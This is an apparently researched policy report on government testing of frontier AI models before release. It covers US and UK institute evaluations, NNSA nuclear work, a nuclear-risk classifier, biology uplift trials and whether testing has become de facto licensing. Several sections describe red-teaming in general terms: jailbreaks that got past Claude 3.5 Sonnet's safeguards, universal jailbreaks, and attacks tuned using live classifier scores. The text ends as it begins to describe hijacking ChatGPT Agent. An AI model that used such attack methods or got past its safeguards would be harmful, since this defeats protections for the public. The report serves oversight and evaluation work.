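# Government testing of frontier AI models before release, and whether it is becoming a licence to operate

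## Who tests frontier models for governments, and what counts as a licence

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Only a few companies train such models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Since 2024 these companies have let government bodies test their strongest models, often before any customer could use them. The testers check whether a model could help someone break into computer networks or build a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon, and whether its safeguards hold up under attack. These safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop the model from giving such help. Neither US federal law nor UK law requires developers to submit models for this testing before release.

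Yet a government has already forced a tested model offline. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. According to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, a British government institute and several private organisations had red-teamed the model's safeguards in the weeks before release, trying to break them as an adversary would. Three days after the launch, the US government used export-control law to bar all foreign nationals from the model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), so it switched the model off for everyone. Users regained access on 1 July, after the government lifted the order.

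Anthropic had volunteered for the tests and no statute prevented the launch, but it still lost the model. Whether that makes government testing a form of permission depends on who does the testing, what they get to see, and what a government can do if it dislikes the result.

### The testing bodies

In the United States, developers deal mainly with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CAISI was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. In autumn 2026 the government renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though most documents from the period use the older abbreviation. NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives its mission as making voluntary agreements with developers and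 leading unclassified evaluations, or structured tests, of what their models can do in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI are memoranda of understanding, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). CAISI reported in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that it had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models. Specialists from other agencies take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, which CAISI convenes, and the agreements also allow for work in classified settings.

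The British counterpart is the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which the government founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, within its science and technology department. It too tests models by agreement with their developers and has no power to delay a release.

The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive computer systems. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which made the NSA's director responsible for deciding which models are "covered frontier models", those whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) highlights this choice because an intelligence agency now makes a decision one might have expected a civilian body such as NIST to make.

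The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) handles nuclear matters. It is the part of the Energy Department that maintains the American nuclear stockpile and oversees the weapons laboratories. Much of what its scientists know about weapon design is secret by law, so a developer without cleared staff can neither write a good test nor grade the answers.

The Defense Department (which the administration also calls the Department of War, and which includes the NSA) is mainly a customer. It buys models for use on classified networks. Unlike a measurement agency, it can put pressure on a developer by ending its business with the company, or by trying to make other contractors do the same.

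### What a government tester does

What testers can learn depends on the kind of access they get. The most limited kind is the interface that paying customers use. It shows how the finished product behaves, but a refusal there reveals little about what the model could answer without its safeguards. Developers therefore often give CAISI versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST. One such version is the "helpful-only" model, which has not had the usual training to refuse dangerous instructions.

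Access to internal documents and data goes further. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes giving both institutes the design of its safeguards, a record of weaknesses it had already found, and the detailed rules on which requests it prohibits. Anthropic also let the testers read live scores from its classifiers, the smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block it when it turns dangerous. Testers can use these scores to see how close a failed request came to getting through and adjust the next attempt, whereas an outside attacker learns only that the request failed.

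The tester measures what the model could do without safeguards. The version without them matters most here, because a model that refuses a question about nerve agents gets the same mark as one that doesn't know the answer. In cybersecurity, the tester may ask the model to find flaws in software and write code that exploits them. In biology and chemistry, much of the testing resembles an exam. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes a recent example, DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that the data company Scale AI built with CAISI. The questions cover topics such as molecular design and synthesis, where the same procedure can serve a good purpose or a bad one. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which generally answered about half the questions correctly. The best scored roughly 67%.

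Scale keeps the questions private because a model that has seen a test during training can score well on it without being more capable. Even without that exposure, the test measures only the model's knowledge. Governments worry about "uplift", the help a model gives a person beyond what that person already knows. Measuring it requires an experiment that compares novices using the model with novices using a search engine.

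Safeguard tests measure how much of that capability an outsider can get at. The tester looks for jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Anthropic gave the two institutes models ranging from undefended to fully protected, so that red-teamers could develop an attack on an undefended version and then refine it against stronger and stronger defences. Developers fear universal jailbreaks, which unlock a whole class of behaviours, far more than narrow ones, which unlock only one.

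A capability test yields a score that can be compared with those of models already on sale, whereas a search for jailbreaks shows only whether the testers found one in the time they had. According to Anthropic, no tester had found a universal jailbreak before Fable 5's launch, but the company expected that somebody eventually would. It also suspects that no developer can currently make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that argument, but if it is right, no company could meet a government's demand for a model without jailbreaks. To set a workable pass mark, a government would have to decide how bad a jailbreak must be before it counts, and by Anthropic's account the industry and governments had no agreed scale for that in June 2026.

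Finally, the tester reports to the developer, which fixes what it can and often sends the new version back for another round. Anthropic described daily contact with the institutes during critical phases. The public sees much less. Michelle De Mooy, an AI governance consultant, wrote in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026) that days after Executive Order 14409, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments. If so, the instruction had exceptions or did not last, because NIST lists among CAISI's news an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released two weeks after the executive order.

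Developers have reasons to put up with government testing. Government teams know about real attackers and secret weapons programmes, knowledge that companies cannot get by hiring. Passing also earns developers credit. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called being tested a "prestige kind of asset" in an interview quoted in TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*. But companies that take part may face probing questions about their models' design and training data, according to the US Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A government store of such details would also attract hackers.

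The main benefit of pre-release testing for a government is early warning. If officials learn that a new model is unusually good at finding software flaws, they can start repairing their own systems before the model is released. This helps even if the government has no power to block the release.

### Licences and their weaker relatives

A licence is permission that the law requires before someone acts. An authority can refuse it, and acting without it is punishable. Several milder arrangements resemble licensing. Under a duty of notification, a developer tells the authority about a model and may then go ahead. Registration puts the developer or the model on an official list, and the authority cannot refuse a complete form on its merits. Certification is a statement by an outside body that a product meets a standard. Buyers may insist on it, but the seller can legally sell without it unless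 a law requires it.

A voluntary standard requires even less, since a company adopts it by choice. One example is the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which the White House and leading AI companies released in autumn 2026. The companies promised internal controls and an audit by an outside auditor of their choosing. Even so, the Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* pointed out that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, might be able to punish a company that breaks a public promise. A voluntary standard can also be a step towards something stricter. Hassabis proposed in July 2026 that developers first submit models voluntarily to a new standards body, for up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had been shown to work, a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the US market,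 which would make them a licence even if the tests themselves stayed the same.

A de facto licence is harder to recognise. No law requires it, but a developer cannot in practice release a model without it. Under section 3(c) of Executive Order 14409, nothing in section 3 authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, and the Congressional Research Service accordingly reads the order as stopping short of licensing. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government acted against Fable 5. The action is compatible with the order on paper, because the disclaimer covers only section 3 and section 5(a) preserves the agencies' other legal powers. The disclaimer would therefore not have protected a developer from export controls.

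Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, concludes in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the scheme is voluntary in name only. He treats the action against Anthropic as an implicit threat to every other developer. His best evidence is that two weeks later OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners and said openly that the government had asked it to. The request and the delay are facts, but Conner infers that OpenAI complied because it feared the same treatment as Anthropic. That is plausible, though a company might also agree to wait because it shares the government's concerns or wants to stay on good terms with officials. Compliance therefore can't establish a de facto licence without evidence of what would have happened if the company had refused.

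### Five questions for every case

Labels such as "voluntary" and "framework" are poor guides, then, and it is more useful to put the same questions to each arrangement:

1. Does the review come before release?
2. Can the government stop or delay the release, whether by legal power or by a request that the developer will honour?
3. Is defying the government too costly? Fines and prison are the plain cases, but lost contracts or an order against the next model may weigh as much.
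4. Are the criteria fixed, and does the developer know them?
5. Is there an appeal?

Government testing acts as a gate when the government reviews a model before release, has the power to stop the release, and defiance has consequences severe enough to deter developers. If any of these is missing, a determined developer can launch without the government's consent. Known criteria and a right of appeal do not affect whether the gate exists, but they determine whether a licence is governed by rules or by the discretion of whoever holds the office.

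De Mooy accepts that some review before release is reasonable, but would judge the criteria by whether a developer can predict, before a training run ends, if its model will face review. Governments can publish such criteria while keeping their methods of assessment classified, as export-control officials have done for decades with the encryption key lengths and hardware speeds that trigger their rules. Earlier rules for AI used the amount of computation spent on training, with thresholds of 10²⁶ operations in the former US federal rule and 10²⁵ in the EU's AI Act. De Mooy would keep such a number only as a first screen, because developers can make a model considerably more capable after its main training without crossing the threshold. The NSA's threshold, by contrast, is classified, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, noted in mid-October that the administration had still not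 released its framework.

De Mooy also wants a maximum period for review, with release as the default when time runs out. Without a deadline, an authority can keep reviewing a model instead of refusing it, which leaves the developer with no decision to contest. For appeals, she wants written reasons and a second authority to hear the case. Executive Order 14409 offers little help with appeals, because under Section 5(c) it creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court. Anthropic raised a similar objection in June, saying that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments but had done so outside any transparent statutory process.

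US drug approval is an example of licensing under set rules, and the answer to all five questions is yes. A company with a new drug must send its trial results to the FDA, the US medicines regulator, and wait for approval before selling it. The FDA can refuse, and selling without approval is a crime. The statute lists the grounds for refusal, including inadequate safety tests and a lack of substantial evidence that the drug works. If the FDA refuses, it gives the company its reasons in writing. The company can run another trial and apply again, or it can ask for a hearing and take a final refusal to a federal appeals court.

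Dietary supplements are regulated much more lightly than drugs. A company that wants to use a new ingredient must usually notify the FDA 75 days before selling the product and send its evidence that the ingredient is safe, but it can then start selling without approval. The FDA can still act against the product later if it proves unsafe. Anthropic's position on 9 June 2026 was closer to a supplement maker's than to a drug company's, because it needed no approval to launch and the government could still take the product off the market afterwards.

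## The 2024 agreements and the first joint tests

Government testing of frontier models began with promises that were not legally binding. In June 2023 the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give his government "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety. It was still unclear what the companies would share, according to The Next Web's *UK’s ‘early access’ to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023).

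A month later the White House announced commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They promised, among other things, internal and external security testing of their AI systems. The commitments were non-binding, according to Jones Day's *Leading Technology Companies Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023). An external tester could be a private security firm, so a company could keep its promise without giving the government access to its models.

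### Bletchley and the first complaints

Developers accepted government testing in principle on 2 November 2023, at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. Ten national governments and the European Union met ten companies there, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement published by the UK government, records their shared view that external tests should take place before and after deployment and that governments had a growing role in making sure this happened. No company committed to handing over a particular model by a particular date, or to holding a release until the testers had finished.

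Sunak presented the outcome as an agreement between countries and companies to test models before release. UKTN's *Companies agree to test safety of AI models before release, says Sunak* (2023) noted at the time that it was unclear whether the agreement bound anyone.

The British government launched UK AISI at the same summit. The institute would not designate any system as "safe" and would not be responsible for release decisions, according to a government statement quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons. This ruled out a licensing role before the institute had tested anything.

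In May 2024 a House of Commons committee said it was concerned by suggestions that the institute had been unable to get access to some developers' models for testing before deployment, Wired-Gov reported. The committee wanted the next government to name any developer that had refused access. Rowe's *MPs on AI* describes such refusals as a breach of the summit agreement.

The charge is hard to judge. The committee was relying on reports in Politico, according to Computer Weekly, and the chair's statement contains no promise precise enough for a company to break. But Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* says that Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic made a firmer commitment before the summit, to give the AI Safety Institute pre-release access to their latest advanced models. Refusing access would have broken that commitment. The AI Safety Institute could have done little about a refusal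 in any case, and the committee worried that it might struggle to get models in future without powers to compel companies, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *Will the UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election*.

### The agreements of August 2024

On 29 August 2024 CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), announced separate memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. Each set up a framework for the institute to receive the company's major new models before and after their public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute and each company would also jointly research how to measure capabilities and risks and how to reduce the risks. CAISI planned to work closely with UK AISI to suggest safety improvements to the developers.

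Most of what the public knows about the terms comes from this announcement. NIST did not explain how long the testers would have, which models counted as "major", or whether the developers would switch off the safeguards. It also did not mention any duty on the companies to wait for results or any power for the institute to block a release. The memoranda may cover some of these points, but Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, describes them as not legally binding, so even a requirement to wait would have been hard to enforce.

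The companies signed when compulsory rules looked possible. California's legislators were about to vote on a bill to regulate AI broadly, perhaps that same week, according to Reuters' *OpenAI, Anthropic sign deals with US govt for AI research and testing* (2024). A working voluntary scheme is a useful argument against a compulsory one, but we can only guess whether this influenced either company. CAISI has since renegotiated both agreements.

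### How the institutes tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

The first joint test came within eight weeks, when CAISI and UK AISI tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release on 22 October 2024. They then tested OpenAI's o1 before its release on 5 December. Much stronger models have since overtaken both. o1 ranked first of 86 models in overall capability at its release and now ranks 124th of 248, according to Epoch AI's page *o1*. The upgraded Sonnet now ranks 157th.

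Each institute ran its own tests but helped the other with methods and with interpreting the results. They had "a limited period of access" to Sonnet, according to their technical report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024), which does not give the number of days. Staff first tried their tests on a practice set of tasks and looked for faults that might make the model seem weaker than it was. They corrected the prompts and the software before running the full set.

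Many of the tests used the model as an agent, which could act on a computer as well as answer questions. The testers' software sent the model a task, a list of tools and a record of the steps so far. The model replied with a command, and the software ran it inside an isolated virtual machine and sent back the output. This cycle repeated until the model finished or reached the step limit.

The institutes ran the same tests on models that were already on sale. For Sonnet these were its own predecessor and OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview, and for o1 they added the upgraded Sonnet. A new model that scores no higher than its rivals gives an attacker little that they could not already get. The main scores, as they stand in NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, were these:

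| Test | Upgraded Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI: 40 public hacking challenges | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| UK AISI: apprentice-level hacking tasks | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| CAISI: improving machine-learning models | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| UK AISI: software engineering | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| UK AISI: general reasoning | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

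### Cybersecurity

The hacking tests were "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model has to break into a target system and find a hidden string of text. A challenge counted as solved if the model succeeded at least once in ten attempts. There were so few challenges that the percentages look more precise than they are. On CAISI's set, Sonnet solved 13 and the best comparison model solved 14. UK AISI's apprentice level, meant to match someone with one to three years in the profession, had 14 tasks in the Sonnet test. Sonnet led there by about one task.

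On CAISI's challenges, o1 stood out more, solving every challenge that any comparison model solved, plus three in cryptography that none of them did. But no model in that test solved a challenge that had taken the first human team more than 75 minutes.

UK AISI's figures for o1 are less consistent. The joint report on that model (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) gives its apprentice-level score as 46% in the summary and 36% in the detailed results. The upgraded Sonnet, now a comparison model, scored 46%, although UK AISI had measured it at 36% in the previous test. Since the model had not changed, the gain must have come from something else, such as chance, changes to the testers' software or the slightly different set of tasks (13 at that level instead of 14). If a regulator had set a pass mark of 40%, the same model would have scored below it in one test and above it in the next.

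### Biology and software

Only CAISI published results in biology. It used LAB-Bench, a public set of multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research, with a baseline from PhD-level scientists. The upgraded Sonnet scored well below the experts on troubleshooting lab protocols, planning DNA cloning and reading scientific figures, and roughly level with them on reading tables. Once CAISI gave it programming tools for analysing DNA and protein sequences, it did slightly better than the experts on questions about those sequences. Testing it without tools would not have shown this, and real users often have such tools.

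With o1, CAISI also checked how much the multiple-choice format raised scores. It rewrote five groups of 40 sequence questions so that the model had to produce the answer itself. Scores generally fell for o1 and most of the comparison models, which suggests that they had got some answers by ruling out the wrong options. Some of o1's new mistakes were tiny, however, such as giving the length of a DNA fragment as 380 instead of 379.

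These questions covered ordinary research, and the institutes acknowledged in the Sonnet report that they had not tested knowledge of biological weapons. After the o1 test, CAISI was still uncertain how the model's scores translated into real-world risk, and it wanted uplift studies based on practical laboratory work.

The software tests assessed whether a model could speed up AI development. CAISI gave each model nine machine-learning problems, such as training a system to identify sea creatures in underwater photographs. A score of 0% meant no improvement on the starting point, and 100% matched the best human result. Sonnet scored 57%, the highest in its round, but its lead over its predecessor was not statistically significant. On UK AISI's machine-learning tasks, which take a human expert an hour or more, Sonnet succeeded once in 20 attempts and its comparison models never did. Both models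 are so far behind current ones that these scores don't show what AI can do today.

### Safeguards

The safeguard tests, which covered only Sonnet, produced the most worrying result. CAISI used variants of public jailbreaks and got the model to comply with most harmful requests in every category it tested. UK AISI reused an attack it had written for the older Sonnet, which worked unchanged on the new one. UK AISI concluded that the safeguards would not reliably stop a determined attacker. Both institutes said this was consistent with earlier research on other public AI systems.

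To judge whether a jailbreak had succeeded, UK AISI used a test drawn partly from a private set of 115 requests for help with crimes, which it had developed in consultation with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. It also asked the jailbroken model harmless graduate-level science questions, because some jailbreaks make a model's answers worse, and worse answers are less useful to an attacker.

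A model that testers see before release may differ from the one customers get. The institutes did not test o1's safeguards, and the version they received lacked some of the protections that OpenAI planned for the public one. It also had trouble using tools and formatting its output. The testers worked around these faults but warned that a better-tuned version might score higher on many tests.

CAISI also brought in other parts of government for the o1 test. Specialists from the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency reviewed records of how the models attempted the hacking challenges. The National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with biology. The NSA thus helped assess frontier models well before Executive Order 14409 gave its director a formal role.

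### Effect on the releases

Both developers received the findings before releasing their models, and the institutes' reports mention no change to either release. A developer may have fixed something without announcing it, but Anthropic released Sonnet even though two governments had easily broken the safeguards they tested. The institutes published their results four weeks after Sonnet's release and 13 days after o1's. OpenAI's safety documentation for o1 mentioned that the two institutes had tested a version of the model but left out what they found.

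There was a reasonable case for going ahead, because neither model was far more capable than those already on sale and delaying them would have done little to limit what attackers could do. For the same reason, the episode is not evidence of what either company would have done with an alarming result.

In both published reports, the institutes warned readers not to take the results as a sign that a system is safe or appropriate for release, and they did not ask for a delay or say whether the models should be released. They called their findings preliminary and said they had covered only a few kinds of risk. They also expected that users with more time would find better ways to use the models and, in Sonnet's case, to get past its safeguards.

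The institutes tested both models before release, so the answer to the first of the five questions is yes. The answer to the other four is no. The institutes had no known power to stop or delay a launch, and NIST announced no penalty for a developer that ignored the findings or stopped cooperating. There was also no pass mark, so developers had no refusal to appeal against.

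## Nuclear and biological testing with the US national laboratories

CAISI and UK AISI published nothing about nuclear weapons after testing Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. Nuclear weapons experts work mainly for the NNSA, the Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency, and for its laboratories, such as Los Alamos in New Mexico. Anthropic has worked with the NNSA on nuclear risks since April 2024. OpenAI partnered with Los Alamos on a study of biological risks.

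### Why a company can't hold the answer key

Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about the design of nuclear weapons is secret unless the government declassifies it, so a company may not legally hold the correct answers to the most dangerous questions. If a model answers one, the company's staff may be unable to tell a correct answer from a convincing mistake.

Security clearances solve only part of the problem. OpenAI has researchers with clearances who advise on AI safety when the national laboratories use its models for nuclear security. But cleared staff can't pass secrets to uncleared colleagues or use them to train a public product. Even graded test results could reveal secrets, because marking an answer correct confirms it.

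Private testers can still do some of this work. Amazon uses a contractor, Nemesys Insights, to test its models for nuclear and radiological risks. According to *The Amazon Nova Family of Models* (2025), the contractor began with red-teaming exercises about how people outside governments might acquire or use illicit nuclear material. Testers can do much of that using public information, but they need non-public information to check the details of a weapon design.

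In October 2024 President Biden ordered the Energy Department to develop a way to test AI models quickly and systematically for nuclear and radiological risks. His memorandum gave the department 120 days and asked for classified and unclassified tests. The department's National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) had already been testing Anthropic's models for six months when he issued the memorandum.

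### From secret tests to a nuclear classifier

The NNSA first tested Claude 3 Sonnet, looking for ways people could misuse it to develop nuclear weapons. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), NNSA staff worked in a top secret environment, and Anthropic believed no frontier model had been used in one before. The pilot programme later covered Claude 3.5 Sonnet and was due to run until February 2025. Anthropic did not disclose the findings, so the public doesn't know whether either model gave a dangerous answer.

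After a year of red-teaming, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of risk indicators, which are signs that a conversation is about developing a nuclear weapon rather than about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The agency wrote the list at a classification level that allowed it to be shared with the company. Anthropic could then learn to recognise worrying questions without knowing the correct answers, which are secret.

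Anthropic used the list to build a classifier that sorts conversations into harmful and harmless. Testing had to protect both the NNSA's secrets and the privacy of Anthropic's users, so the company took example prompts from the NNSA and generated more than 300 artificial ones, a number given in FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. It ran them through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked them against the correct labels. Anthropic then refined the classifier and repeated the cycle.

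Anthropic announced the classifier on 21 August 2025, reporting 96% accuracy, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025). Anthropic says the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, raised no false alarms and labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. These figures imply that about 73% of the prompts were harmful, because the 5.2% of harmful prompts it missed made up 3.8% of all prompts. In a test of 300 prompts, about 80 would be harmless.

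Eighty harmless conversations are too few to show that false alarms are rare. A classifier that wrongly flags 3% of such conversations would still have about a 9% chance of flagging none of the 80.

A rate of 3% would be a serious problem in real use, where almost every conversation is harmless. Suppose that people have a million conversations with a model and 100 of them are harmful. A classifier with Anthropic's detection rate would catch about 95 of the 100. The false-alarm rate then determines how easily reviewers can find those 95 among the flagged conversations:

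| False-alarm rate | Harmless conversations flagged | Share of flagged conversations that are harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | about 30,000 | 0.3% |
| 1% | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.01% | about 100 | 49% |

At a 1% false-positive rate, reviewers would read roughly 105 harmless conversations for every harmful one. If the classifier blocked conversations automatically, it would deny thousands of students, engineers and doctors answers to legitimate questions.

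Anthropic tested the classifier on part of Claude's traffic, and it raised some false alarms. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, the classifier flagged some conversations that were only about those events. Another tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, had enough context to identify these as harmless.

Anthropic offers less evidence that the classifier catches harmful requests in live use. It gives one example, in which its own red-teamers sent deliberately worrying prompts without knowing that the classifier was running, and the classifier caught them. The announcement includes no detection or false-alarm rates for live traffic. The earlier test also provides little evidence of how the classifier handles disguised questions, because Anthropic modelled the test prompts on the NNSA's examples.

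### Biology at Los Alamos

In biology, a novice can find much of the relevant knowledge in public sources but usually lacks practical skill. Los Alamos therefore studied what people could do in a laboratory with a model's help.

OpenAI announced the project in July 2024. The plan was to test how GPT-4o's vision and voice features could help people in a physical laboratory, using what Los Alamos National Laboratory described as a safe protocol of standard tasks. In early trials, however, volunteers found the video and voice features distracting, and the model often told them to press a red button on equipment that had no such button. The researchers switched to OpenAI's o1, which the volunteers used through text.

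*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned ten Los Alamos employees with no experience of laboratory biology to use either o1 and the internet or the internet alone, with five people in each group. Over three days, each participant had to insert DNA into *E. coli* bacteria, get the bacteria to produce proinsulin (which the body turns into insulin), and collect the bacteria for analysis. Anyone who failed could try once more.

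On the first attempt, three of the five participants with o1 finished, compared with one of the five without it. After the second attempts, four with o1 and three without it had finished. One finisher in each group had produced no detectable proinsulin, so the confirmed successes were three with o1 and two without it.

The groups were too small to draw much from these differences. Even if o1 had no effect, chance would produce a first-attempt gap at least this large in its favour about one time in four. Specialists also helped participants who got stuck, and most of the internet group eventually finished, which left little room for o1 to improve on their result.

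The researchers call their work a pilot and describe the results as consistent with uplift. Los Alamos National Laboratory had already made a stronger claim in its July 2025 summary, *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research*, which says the findings show ways AI can improve novices' skills. OpenAI provided the models and technical advice, and Los Alamos paid for the study.

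A much larger trial had less alarming results. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports that access to language models made no significant difference to the main outcome among 153 novices. Participants who used the models more did no better, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a September review, calls the evidence on laboratory tasks mixed.

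These trials used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may help more. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that its test results for Claude Sonnet 5 were consistent with significant uplift in known chemical and biological weapons for people with basic technical training. It based this on automated tests and ran no trials with human participants. The 153-person trial is a reason for caution, because it found that strong scores on knowledge tests may overstate how much a model helps at the laboratory bench. A new trial would be the best way to find out whether current models help more.

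### Both programmes in 2026, and Google DeepMind

Neither partnership appears to have published a new round of tests in 2026. On a page about the Energy Department's Genesis Mission to use AI in science, Anthropic lists the nuclear classifier among its "past projects" with the department and describes further work only as a possibility.

Its safety reports have changed as well. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February, has a section on radiological and nuclear risks and compares the model with a threshold that covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The weapons thresholds in the June report on Sonnet 5 cover only chemical and biological ones. The NNSA may still be testing Claude in secret, so the change doesn't prove that the nuclear work has stopped.

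The agency now has better facilities for running commercial software on secret data. In mid-2026 it authorised its first cloud system for such data, which it built with Amazon Web Services, according to FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission*. The agency said the system would support the Genesis Mission, and the article mentions no plan to test frontier models on it. Brandon Williams, the head of the NNSA, said the government could no longer set the pace in AI and had to keep up with industry.

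Google DeepMind appears to have no public equivalent of the NNSA partnership. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes the company's own safety rules, which cover nuclear and radiological misuse. The outside testers the report lists for Gemini 3 are private organisations, including Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode. All 17 national laboratories can use some of the company's research tools, according to Google Cloud, but as users of its models, not testers. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reported that Google DeepMind signed an agreement with CAISI in May 2026 that allows testing in classified settings. Nuclear specialists could take part in such tests through the TRAINS Taskforce.

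### Can outsiders judge the results?

The computer scientist Thorsten Holz complains in *Who checks what AI can do?* that the most important findings about frontier AI are the hardest to verify, because much of the evidence stays inside the companies. Secrecy law makes the problem worse for nuclear tests. Anthropic published the classifier's scores, but the public has to trust the company and the NNSA that the test was good. In August 2026 the Cato Institute raised a similar objection to the White House's testing framework, asking how people could know that models were safe if nobody published the evaluations.

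Publishing details of the tests could cause the harm they are meant to prevent. A list of a model's correct answers would help a weapons programme, and the NNSA's indicators would help people evade the classifier. This justifies keeping the questions and answers secret. It is a weaker reason to withhold the classifier's false-alarm rate on live traffic, which would reveal little about weapons and let outsiders judge Anthropic's claim that the classifier "appears to strike the right balance".

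A second group of cleared experts could also check the first group's work. The Federation of American Scientists has published a proposal for federally funded research centres to act as outside assessors of the government's classified cyber benchmark. The same approach could work for nuclear tests and would catch some technical errors, but the public would still have to trust experts who depend on government money.

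Whether Claude needs a nuclear classifier at all is harder to settle. Without the red-teaming results, outsiders can't tell whether the model knew anything dangerous to begin with. Romero-Severson and colleagues point out that governments can limit nuclear threats by controlling fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that a bomb needs, while biological threats can start from common equipment and materials. A lone user with perfect instructions still couldn't build a bomb without fissile material, so good instructions would be more useful to a state that already had it.

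Anthropic defends the classifier on the grounds that nuclear conversations are rare but the stakes are high. A filter that is cheap to run and seldom interferes with legitimate work could be worthwhile even if the risk is small, but this argument again depends on the unpublished false-alarm rate. In biology, at least some evidence suggests that people attempt misuse. Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had blocked research that could have led to biological weapons, according to PBS News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026). This is the company's own account, and it doesn't establish whether the attempts would have succeeded.

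### The five questions

Neither programme made government consent a condition of release. Anthropic had already released both Claude models that the NNSA is known to have tested, and Los Alamos used a version of ChatGPT that was already on sale. The NNSA has since evaluated other Claude models, perhaps some of them before release.

Neither partnership came with any announced power to stop or delay a launch, or any penalty for a company that withdrew. If Anthropic had withdrawn, it would have lost access to expertise that it can't easily replace, and a company that wants government contracts has reason to stay on good terms with the Energy Department. These incentives are much weaker deterrents than a fine or a ban.

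Anthropic knows the NNSA's risk indicators, but these are criteria for judging conversations and do not set a pass mark for a model. Romero-Severson and colleagues likewise say that regulators do not currently use uplift studies to make go-or-no-go decisions. The researchers consider it impractical to run a laboratory study for every new model because each one can take months. They would instead use a few large studies to find out how uplift happens, then build faster tests from the results.

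Since nobody was deciding whether a model could be released, the companies had nothing to appeal. If the government made testing models for nuclear risks compulsory, it would need an unusual appeals process, because a company can't easily contest a result when it isn't allowed to see the answers used to score its model.

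## Attacks on safeguards by government testers in 2025

In 2024 CAISI and UK AISI broke the safeguards of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with little effort, and Anthropic released the model anyway. By 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic were adding new layers of protection against people seeking help with weapons. The government testers attacked those layers repeatedly while the companies' engineers repaired what they broke. Both companies published accounts of the work on 12 September 2025.

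### CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent

ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI released in July 2025, browses websites and carries out tasks on a computer for its user. It can work on sites where the user has logged in, so anyone who hijacks it could do serious damage.

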